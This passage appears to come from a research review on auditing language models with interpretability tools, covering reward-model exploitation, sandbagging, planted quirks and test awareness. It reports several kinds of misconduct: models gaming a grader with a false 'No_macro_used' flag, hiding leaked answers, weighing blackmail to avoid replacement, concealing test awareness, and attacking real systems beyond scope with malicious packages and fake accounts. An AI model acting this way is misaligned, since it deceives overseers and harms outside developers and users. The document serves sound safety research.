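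Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to where sentences fall in BERT's activation space. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to come from the same small neighborhood and resemble one another.

Language models can make the same mistake as the annotators. In one of Heap and colleagues' random models, a feature was active on "Stark" in the names of a Mississippi town, a lighting company and a film character. The labeling model described the feature as nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

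SAE features are supposed to separate concepts better than single neurons do, but their labels still come from selected examples. A label based on ordinary web pages may be wrong for transcripts of an AI agent writing code. Auditors can reduce this risk by checking important labels on the kind of text they are auditing, including text where the feature is only weakly active.

### Easy to read or easy to check

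Research on people who use AI advice suggests that catching errors depends on how easily a reader can check an explanation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that explanations can make people rely too much on an AI, but reduce this overreliance when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone. It also describes two kinds of error: following wrong advice and missing problems that the tool didn't flag. The second is especially dangerous in an audit because a short explanation leaves out so much.

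In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged factual claims with different kinds of AI help. When the AI's judgment was right, showing people only the evidence it had found raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 61.5% without help and 64.0% with the evidence, a difference that was not significant. Some other forms of help made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

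*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar problem with showing people an AI's answers. On 122 questions where the AI was unsure, seeing its top two answers helped people considerably when the AI was right but not meaningfully when it was wrong. This difference did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers.

Shorter explanations are generally quicker to read, unless shortening them introduces unfamiliar terms. Easy-to-read explanations can help people predict what a model will do, but mainly in cases the explanation covers, and they can raise confidence much more than accuracy. None of these experiments found that easier reading helped people catch more errors, and in three of the four apartment experiments, seeing the formula made people catch fewer. Auditors could borrow two precautions from this research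 by writing down what they expect before they read an explanation and asking for evidence they can check alongside each claim, such as the relevant passage or the result of an intervention.

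## Audits of models with planted misbehavior

The people in these reading experiments knew what they had to predict, but auditors usually don't know what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is. Researchers recreate this situation in auditing games by planting a behavior in a model, then count how often auditors find it with different tools.

### A model that exploits its reward model

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an influential game of this kind, in which they gave their model a motive that ordinary training could plausibly produce. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate a reply. Reward models make systematic mistakes, and a language model that learns about these mistakes can score well with replies that people don't want.

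Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the target model learned to do this in two stages. In the first, its training text included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but others were dangerous, such as an aversion to advising users to see a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so. Auditors could easily notice chocolate in a recipe, but to win they had to find out what the odd behaviors had in common.

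Three of the four human teams found the planted misbehavior, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were among the tools that made this possible. But Anthropic explains that interpretability tools worked in these early games by helping auditors trace the odd behavior to the training data that caused it.

In a follow-up, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the first SAE was little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating text. That would still be useful to an auditor, but a real model's misbehavior may come from very few documents, or from none in particular.

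### The rerun without training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game in 2026. Their auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the original game. They trained an NLA and a new SAE on general text without the invented documents. The agent could always chat with the target and, depending on the version of the test, could also use the NLA, the SAE or a search of the target's training data. It won if its final report established that the target knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, rather than only listing odd behaviors.

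Without access to the training data, agents won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The SAE did not reliably improve the results in any version of the test.

In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and ran the NLA on the reply. Some of the resulting texts described the chocolate as an example of known reward-model biases. The SAE had features for chocolate in recipes and for other single quirks, but none for the idea connecting them. An SAE can only detect features in its dictionary, and general text contains many recipes but very little about the flaws of reward models. An NLA has no fixed dictionary, so it can describe a rare idea in ordinary words.

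The NLA also had an advantage because its verbalizer began as a copy of the target, which had already learned about the fictional study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think training the NLA drew out this knowledge. The comparison is still realistic for developers, who can build an NLA from the model they want to examine, but an outside auditor who can only send the model messages cannot build one.

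Whether the NLA could reveal the motive depended on the layer. The researchers trained both tools just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained NLAs two thirds of the way through, the texts often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. They used that same depth for the NLAs in their general evaluations, so they would have missed the motive at their usual depth. In a real audit, nobody would know the right layer in advance, and training an NLA for each of several layers would be expensive.

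An NLA could win despite making many false claims because the agent needed only one correct idea, and NLAs are more reliable about general themes than about details. Reward-model bias came up repeatedly, most often at the token that marks the start of the model's reply. If an explanation suggested something false, the agent could test it by talking to the target model and would lose only some time.

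The game also doesn't penalize an agent for suspecting every model of hiding something, because the target always has a hidden motive. A text that describes a nonexistent motive could do more damage in an audit of a model that might be harmless.

A success rate of 12–15% is low for a single audit, but an auditor can run an agent many times. If runs were independent, ten runs with a 13% success rate would have about a 75% chance of finding the motive at least once, compared with 26% at a 3% success rate. The auditor would then have to recognize the right report among about nine wrong ones.

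Training data remained very useful when the agent could search it. Agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could search everything. Agents tended to assume that misbehavior comes from the later stages of training, so they searched data from those stages when they had it. With only the pretraining text, they often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately. An NLA helped agents that had all the data, but not those that had only the pretraining text. It did not help either group find significantly more of the individual quirks.

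### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Testing a tool on one model with one motive can't show how well it works in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to test tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They trained each of 14 behaviors into the model in four ways.

Half of the models learned their behavior from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half from 40,000 documents that describe it. Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. Some models learned only to imitate replies with the confession edited out. Others also learned from the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, which made them less likely to confess.

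The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It audited each of the 56 models 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The table shows the average success rates the researchers give for nine of the tool sets.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
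| Writing the start of the target's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the target toward honesty | 22.3% |

The helper writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs the target on all of them and returns the results. None of the three best tools reads activations.

Raw text completion, the most successful tool, worked best on models trained on documents, where it raised the success rate to 83–87%. These models had been trained on thousands of documents about their own behavior, so they could easily generate another. The tool therefore recovers something close to the training data, which is partly the same advantage that SAEs had in the early auditing games. On models trained on conversations, the helper-based tools brought much smaller gains, which largely disappeared for the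 more secretive models.

Five of the 13 tool sets included a tool that works on the model's internals: SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles or one of two kinds of steering. These tools helped only on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On conversation-trained models with the weaker training, they changed the rate by about one percentage point. On models with the stronger training against confession, agents did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse with these tools than with chat alone. SAEs and the logit lens added little for any class of model.

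SAEs did make a large difference for one model, which expressed skepticism about AI regulation whenever a user brought up specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE, whose features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. But it succeeded in 14 audits with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two helper-based tools.

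The way AuditBench presents SAEs may have put them at a disadvantage. The agent received features from 50 fixed, general prompts and couldn't ask for the features behind a reply it found suspicious. If a behavior appears only in conversations about legislation, a general prompt may not activate the relevant features. In the rerun of the auditing game, agents could run the NLA on a suspicious reply. Sheshadri and colleagues also tuned their tools on 12 models that all had the weaker training against confession, which may have contributed to the poor results on the other models.

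### When an agent has the evidence but misses the behavior

Sheshadri and colleagues also evaluated each tool's output without running a full audit. They gave a language model the output along with the true behavior and asked whether the output would point an auditor toward that behavior. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent, a difference they call the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the gap arises because recognizing an answer is easier than thinking of it. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE results included features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which are good evidence for someone who already knows about the cheating. But the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never gave the model an impossible problem. Evidence in plain English could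 also mislead them. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and summaries of test conversations described this, but agents mistook it for flattery.

Agents also neglected useful tools. They never tried text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it without a helper. When they could write the start of the target's reply, they often chose words that the target would probably have used anyway. The helper made such a difference because it tried many unusual prompts without the agent having to think of them.

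Agents given other tools made less use of methods that worked. Agents that read the test summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behavior. Steering toward honesty was worse, because it often made the target falsely confess to misbehavior. On the easiest class of models to audit, the summaries lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points and steering lowered it by 11.

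A shorter list of features is better for an auditor only up to a point. The researchers found the SAE's raw output too long and noisy for an agent, so they had a language model remove features that concerned only syntax and score how well the remaining features at each token fit a common theme. They tried cut-offs for this score from 0 to 1, and 0.4 worked best. Lower cut-offs let through too much noise, and higher ones removed too much evidence. The researchers chose the cut-off using the judge that knew the answer, so the best length for an agent may differ.

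A more capable agent might close much of the gap. Haiku 4.5 was not among the strongest models even at release, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of helper to matter less as agents improve. Until then, a tool's score alone is a poor guide to how much it will help in an audit.

### Auditing models that may be innocent

AuditBench has the same weakness as the auditing game, since every model it targets has planted misbehavior. The UK AI Security Institute ran a game that also included harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team of researchers prepared five models for another team to classify. Two of the models were sandbagging, which means they hid their abilities during tests, and they did badly on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the first team gave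 them distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they got two right, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

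The sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes. Probes did better than reading the transcripts, and correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbaggers across many tests, but double negatives also triggered them. To win, the auditors had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee rated at least 4 for clarity on a seven-point scale. The probes' results were hard to explain and to trust, which made the probes less useful even though they had some ability to detect misbehavior.

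The best method was to train a model briefly on a single correct answer. This restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The researchers tried SAEs only after they knew which models were sandbagging. They found SAEs somewhat promising, but didn't find strong evidence that they would have identified those models with SAEs during the game.

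Auditors do much better when a model isn't trained to conceal its misbehavior. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested three models trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it, along with two harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. The two studies differ in many ways, but together they suggest that audits can be dependable when misbehavior is open but nearly useless when it is carefully concealed.

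### Behavior that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues find the natural behavior for their prediction test with an automated method called CHIVE, which runs a model on real user conversations and looks for replies that seem strange. An AI agent then edits the prompt in different ways, collects 30 new replies for each edit and checks whether the strange behavior becomes more or less common.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies describing a short function for generating random numbers. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", although the code didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. These names had misled the model: when the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies.

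The predictor's estimates are scored against the results of these experiments. The predictor, also a language model, reads the original conversation and estimates the probability that a proposed edit will change the behavior. An edit counts as changing the behavior if it changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the difference was at most 15 points. The table gives the predictors' AUC, where 0.5 is chance, for 1,294 edits to Gemma's prompts, with and without tools that read Gemma's activations.

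| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool improved on reading the conversation, and two of them made Gemini perform clearly worse. The length of the explanation made no difference. Opus did about equally well whether it saw NLA texts or SAE features for 16, 32 or 64 tokens at a time, and giving it the NLA's text for every token in short conversations didn't help.

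The tools usually described the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behavior, but rarely the connection between them. The NLA texts that the predictor read stated the cause explicitly for only three of 479 edits that changed the behavior. Weaker hints were more common but mostly repeated what the predictor could already tell from the conversation.

Predictors also seem to have read too much into what the NLA's explanations left out. When the NLA changed a predictor's answer, the change was toward "this edit won't matter" more than 80% of the time. This raised accuracy from 74% to 81% for edits that had no effect, but lowered it from 73% to 63% for edits that had one.

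In one helpful example, a user wanted a small model for a chatbot, and Gemma recommended one that can't write text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must answer in natural language. Nothing in the NLA's texts suggested that Gemma distinguished between models that write text and models that don't, so the predictor correctly lowered its estimate of the chance that the edit would matter.

In another case, Gemma filled in the name of a Twitch streamer, "xqc", that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from an unrelated tool's default setting. The NLA's texts were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

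Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs mainly for suggesting hypotheses, which this test doesn't measure. Karvonen and colleagues reply that a language model may be able to suggest them without an NLA. They took four cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a strange behavior and gave older Claude models only a description of the behavior. In every case, the models named the right cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The sample is small, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes. The reply also doesn't apply when nobody has noticed the strange behavior yet. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools could be valuable for scanning many conversations or finding a planted quirk.

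CHIVE is also limited to behavior that appears in at least 30% of replies and has a cause that can be removed by editing the prompt. An auditor who could make that edit could observe its effect instead of predicting it. The tools matter most when auditors can't run such an experiment, for example when a model may have behaved well because it suspected a test. Failing on CHIVE's easier cases is a bad sign for how the tools would do on these harder ones, but it doesn't prove they would fail.

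### Whether planted behavior is a fair test

The main objection to all these games is that planted behavior may be unusually easy to find. Researchers normally plant it by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Julian Minder and colleagues found that such training leaves a trace in the activations that can reveal its subject even on unrelated text. An auditor can therefore look for ideas that don't belong in the conversation. For example, "reward-model bias" stands out in an NLA's text when the reply is about omelettes. In CHIVE, the names "max" and "min" were already in the prompt, so no tool would have flagged them as strange. This could explain why the same kinds of tools helped in auditing games but failed in CHIVE.

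*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the planting method matters. The researchers used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles and other tools still detected quirks much more easily with some training methods than with others. Quirks planted by the most realistic method, which worked them into the data from one stage of the model's original training, were usually among the hardest to detect.

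Quirks were even harder to find in models that had learned them from another model's replies. Activation oracles led to the right answer 41% of the time for the directly trained models but only 16% for these students. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that training on artificial text leaves a recognizable style in a model, and that students trained on another model's ordinary replies don't pick it up. The tools did best when they could compare a model with a version that lacked the quirk, which auditors of a new frontier model often don't have.

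These models had only about a billion parameters and their quirks were harmless, so the exact figures may not carry over to a large model with a dangerous motive. But the result makes it hard to trust a success rate that comes from a single training method. Mixing in ordinary data, a common remedy, did not reliably fix the problem. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the quirk substantially harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

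Planting misbehavior can also make an audit unrealistically hard. Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbagging models learned to underperform directly, without reasoning about it. A model that began underperforming without being trained to might reveal its plan in its written reasoning, at least until it learned to hide that too. AuditBench's training against confession may also make models better at lying than ordinary training would.

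Planting a behavior may also damage the model and prevent a tool from working. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined models from *Pando* (2026), a collection of 720 models with hidden decision rules, such as when to recommend buying a car. Some of these models had learned to answer only yes or no, even when asked for a reason. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models with a gentler method, and the logit lens improved most on those that regained the most general ability. The lens also worked better on those of 19 Szablewski and colleagues' models that had kept more general knowledge.

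A model that can no longer hold a normal conversation distorts comparisons between asking the model and reading its activations. It makes asking look less useful than it is, and may make the logit lens look worse as well. *Pando* found that when a model explains itself truthfully, asking it works at least as well as any tool that reads its internals.

Researchers still need planted behavior to score auditors, but they can make the test fairer. Szablewski and colleagues propose testing each tool on models trained with several methods, while keeping the strength of the behavior equal. Wang and colleagues would also check that a model has kept its abilities and still writes naturally. NLAs' success in the auditing game doesn't yet meet this standard. It comes from one target model, and researchers planted that model's motive partly by training it on documents. In AuditBench, tools that work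 on a model's internals clearly helped only on models trained on documents.

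## Reports from audits before release

An audit before release has no planted behavior to check the findings against, so auditors have to confirm each finding in some other way. Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and has published several cases in enough detail to show how its researchers got from a strange reply to an explanation.

### Russian replies to English prompts

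Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's texts already mentioned Russian at tokens before "vodka". They described the user as a non-native speaker whose first language was "really" Russian. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

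They then looked at five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often the NLA's texts mentioned each language. The texts repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the reply began, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. A single mention of Russian would have been weak evidence, since NLA texts often contain invented details. But if these mentions had been invented, some of them should have been of the wrong language.

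The texts often named the language before the prompt contained any plausible clue to it. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to guess the user's actual language from slight hints. The researchers later found such examples in the training data.

This is the best confirmed of the published cases, because anyone with access to the data can read the faulty examples without interpreting activations. Their presence in the data doesn't prove that they caused every switch. Retraining the model without them would test this more directly, but it would be expensive.

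The NLA helped by suggesting where to look. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine a question to an activation oracle that would have revealed the same thing. They also give more weight to unprompted mentions, because an oracle can guess a plausible answer from the question. But the older Claude models in Karvonen and colleagues' test often guessed the cause of a strange behavior from a description alone, so a developer might have reached the same hypothesis without an NLA.

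In another case, Opus 4.6 kept giving 48 as the answer to a problem although its written calculations repeatedly gave 24. Before reading the NLA's texts, the researchers suspected that it had memorized math problems with wrong answers. The texts helped them trace the behavior to its training data.

### A tool result that the model ignored

Automated tests showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one test, the user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

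From the outside, this could be a deliberate lie about the tool's result, or the model could have worked out the answer beforehand and largely ignored the tool. The NLA's texts suggested the second explanation, that the model had calculated 491 in advance and went back to that number when it replied. Some texts mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch as it replied but had not planned to deceive anyone.

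They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model processed the original problem, before it called the tool. The graph also indicated that the final answer depended more on this early calculation than on the tool's result, though both contributed. SAEs gave the agents in the auditing games little help, but here one was useful for testing a specific claim about a single reply.

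The graph supports the account of the arithmetic much better than the conclusion about deception. That conclusion depends on the NLA's texts not mentioning deception earlier, and NLA texts leave out a lot. In Denamganaï's experiment, they never mentioned hints that had changed the model's answers.

The researchers read the explanations for themes, gave a specific claim more weight if it recurred at several tokens, and checked facts against the conversation. They then looked for a different kind of evidence, which Anthropic says it generally tries to do before fully trusting a finding. The researchers did not accept either explanation on the basis of its brevity or how well it reconstructed the activation.

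### Unspoken reasoning about a grader

During training, Mythos Preview received a programming task that prohibited macros, which are stored commands that a program can reuse. It used one anyway and set a variable named `No_macro_used` to `True` near the top of its script. It wrote nothing about a grader, but the NLA's texts described the model as thinking about one and treating the variable as a trick to mislead the grader.

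The script contains both the macro and the false statement, which confirms part of this, and a careful reader could have suspected deception without an NLA. The texts' further claim that the model had a grader in mind is harder to confirm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied grader awareness further in Opus 4.6, using the experiment in which a reward for even numbers led the model to ignore a request for an odd one. That result was fragile, since changing the size of the reward greatly changed how often the model gave even numbers, and the experiment did not seem to work through Anthropic's public interface. The experiment shows that a hint about rewards can influence a Claude model, but not what Mythos Preview was doing when it wrote the script.

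*Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarizes a second case from Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview. The model ran a database query that was too broad and exposed answers it was not supposed to see. It submitted the leaked value but widened the margin of error so that the answer would not look implausibly precise. SAE features for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active at the time. The NLA's explanation included the phrase "generating a strategic response to cheat while maintaining plausible deniability".

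Agreement between the two tools is stronger evidence than either result alone, especially since an SAE can't produce a made-up explanation. But both tools read the same model's activations, so their agreement is evidence that the model represented something like concealment. It isn't evidence that this representation caused the model to widen the margin. The final version of Mythos Preview did not show either behavior in testing. According to IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, but Anthropic did not consider reckless and deceptive behavior completely absent from the final one.

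### Measuring unspoken test awareness

A model may behave well in a safety test because it has recognized the test. Auditors can notice this if the model writes down its suspicion, but it may not do so. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could use blackmail to avoid being replaced. In one run, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail without mentioning a test, but the NLA's text contained the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

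To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's side of each conversation and had the NLA describe the activation at each. They then used a language model to judge whether each description referred to a test, and counted a conversation as test-aware if at least one did. Two of the researchers also judged 186 descriptions, and the language model's judgments matched theirs 97% of the time.

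By this measure, Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested in 16% of conversations in a test of destructive actions while coding, although it never wrote this down. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and Anthropic found a rate under 1% in ordinary conversations on its website. The measure flagged two of 50 internal conversations with Anthropic's coding assistant, both about designing tests. Ten of 16 tests had rates above 5%, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

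The percentages depend heavily on how many tokens the NLA reads. If each description had the same independent chance of mentioning a test, a rate of 16% for 50 tokens would mean that about one description in 290 mentioned one. The rate would then be about 3% for 10 tokens and about 50% for 200. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the numbers only for comparisons.

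Nobody can observe whether a model believes that it is in a test, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect this belief and checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction:

| What they changed | What they found |
|---|---|
| Tests or ordinary use | Higher rates on many tests than in ordinary use |
| Added or subtracted a direction for "this is a test" in the activations | Rates rose and fell as expected on all six tests |
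| Rewrote test prompts to be more realistic | Rates fell or stayed the same on all eleven tests |

The direction in the second row came from comparing activations for a prompt that announces a test with those for a similar prompt that doesn't. In one rewrite, Claude turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Several of the drops after rewriting were small enough to be due to chance.

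An NLA could pass these checks without detecting a belief. Test prompts look different from ordinary ones, and rewriting them makes the difference smaller, so an NLA that only described the style of the prompt would produce the same pattern in the first and last rows. Adding a direction to the activations leaves the prompt unchanged, but it puts the idea of a test into the activations the NLA reads, so the NLA should mention one. Together, the checks make it likely that the measure detects some representation of testing, but they don't show that the representation influenced what the model did.

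The measure also failed in the blackmail test, where the NLA found less awareness than the model openly stated. This seems to be mainly because the model's suspicion took up a small part of a reply thousands of tokens long, and 50 random tokens usually missed it. But even at tokens right next to the written suspicion, the NLA's texts did not mention a test. A low reading is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed a test. Reading every token would help only partly, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. Many conversations in a real audit are longer than that.

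Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that tools for reading Mythos Preview's internals suggested unspoken suspicion in about 29% of the transcripts from behavioral testing.

### Incidents that the audits did not predict

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find a secret piece of data on a target machine. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and the company had never tested models on an exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems.

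The audits had found milder behavior. In its report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that analyses of its internals indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. The tools had pointed to a real problem but had not shown how extreme the model's actions could be.

The worst of the four incidents also involved Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most people install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. The model kept writing that the internet it was using was simulated. In July, Anthropic mostly accepted that the model believed this and called the incidents closer to operational failures. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

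The strongest evidence against those statements came from the model's behavior. When researchers showed its tool outputs one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies classified 79% as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the moment when it committed to the upload. Adding realistic evidence raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. It abandoned the original route only when the output included a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

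Anthropic also used two tools that read activations, NLAs and the template lens. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Where the model called its environment simulated, words of doubt such as "perhaps" scored high at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in matched passages. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated, the NLA's texts suggested that it was real. Nothing in the nearby text expressed doubt, so the NLA was not simply repeating the model's words.

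These results are weak. The difference between 11.6% and 8.2% is small, and the 44 cases would be more informative alongside the rate for passages that don't mention a simulation. The NLA's claims also vary in what they establish. One text described a real payment page with a button for one US dollar, which could reflect an unspoken belief that the internet was real or could describe a page that looked like an ordinary payment page.

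A similar problem affected the search for rationalization. In 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, the NLA's texts repeatedly described the model as rationalizing, for instance as "building a justification for continuing". The researchers counted an answer only if the NLA gave such descriptions for at least ten tokens in three of five runs. But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the NLA may only have described that argument.

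For another model, an unreleased research model, the NLA gave a stable signal of rationalization in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but continued anyway. It gave no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This suggests that the signal isn't random, but the comparison is inconclusive because the answers in which the model stopped also contained no argument for continuing that the NLA could describe.

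Anthropic calls the evidence from activations inconclusive on its own. It trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This ranking is cautious, but the Mythos 5 incident shows that readable text can also mislead. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact to look for sabotage and recklessness. These monitors would have missed the incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

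### A second incident and the newest models

Mythos 5 also attacked real targets during tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. In nine of 43 runs, its actions went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated developer's project and used fake accounts to push for the code's approval.

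Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested the model's explanation that the developer was part of the exercise. They took a summary of its work from just before the attack and added evidence that the developer was real and unconnected to the test. They either asked the model about the developer or let it continue with simulated tools. When asked, the model usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope once the summary had about four additions. But it still attacked in every run when allowed to continue, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

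This confirms the mismatch between statements and behavior without requiring anyone to interpret an activation. Asking a model can also be a poor check on an explanation, because here the answers were correct but an auditor who relied on them would have predicted the wrong behavior.

Newer Claude models attacked much less often in both organizations' experiments. Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while the institute can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognized a test (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Järviniemi and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 wrote more often that someone might be evaluating its alignment, and models that wrote this generally did not attack. Written reasoning can't show how often a model suspected this without writing it down.

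Tests of OpenAI's models have this problem too. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI ran it through simulated cybersecurity exercises. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that in these exercises the model created false identities to deceive developers and attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Järviniemi and colleagues later left GPT-6 Astra out of the main experiments in their study of the Mythos 5 incident because it recognized simulations too often for them to trust the results.

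Anthropic now measures test awareness differently. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the behavioral audit, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that the readings connect the awareness to a specific choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the share of transcripts that reached this score:

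| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures aren't comparable with the 16% and 26% for Opus 4.6, which required only a mention of a test. Using the new score means making a stronger claim, because it also includes the effect of the awareness on the model's behavior. One way to check for that effect would be to suppress the awareness and see whether the model's choice changes. cheema objects that Anthropic's report gives little or no estimate of how much test awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, or in which direction. Without one, a reader can't tell whether the 43% should lower confidence in the audit slightly or a great deal.

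### What the published cases leave out

All the cases here in which researchers read a model's activations come from Anthropic, which built both the models and the NLAs and chose which cases to publish. A developer has more reason to publish a case in which an NLA's text led researchers to faulty training data than one in which it gave them a false lead. The cases therefore show that an NLA can help in a real audit, but not how often it does or how much time it wastes.

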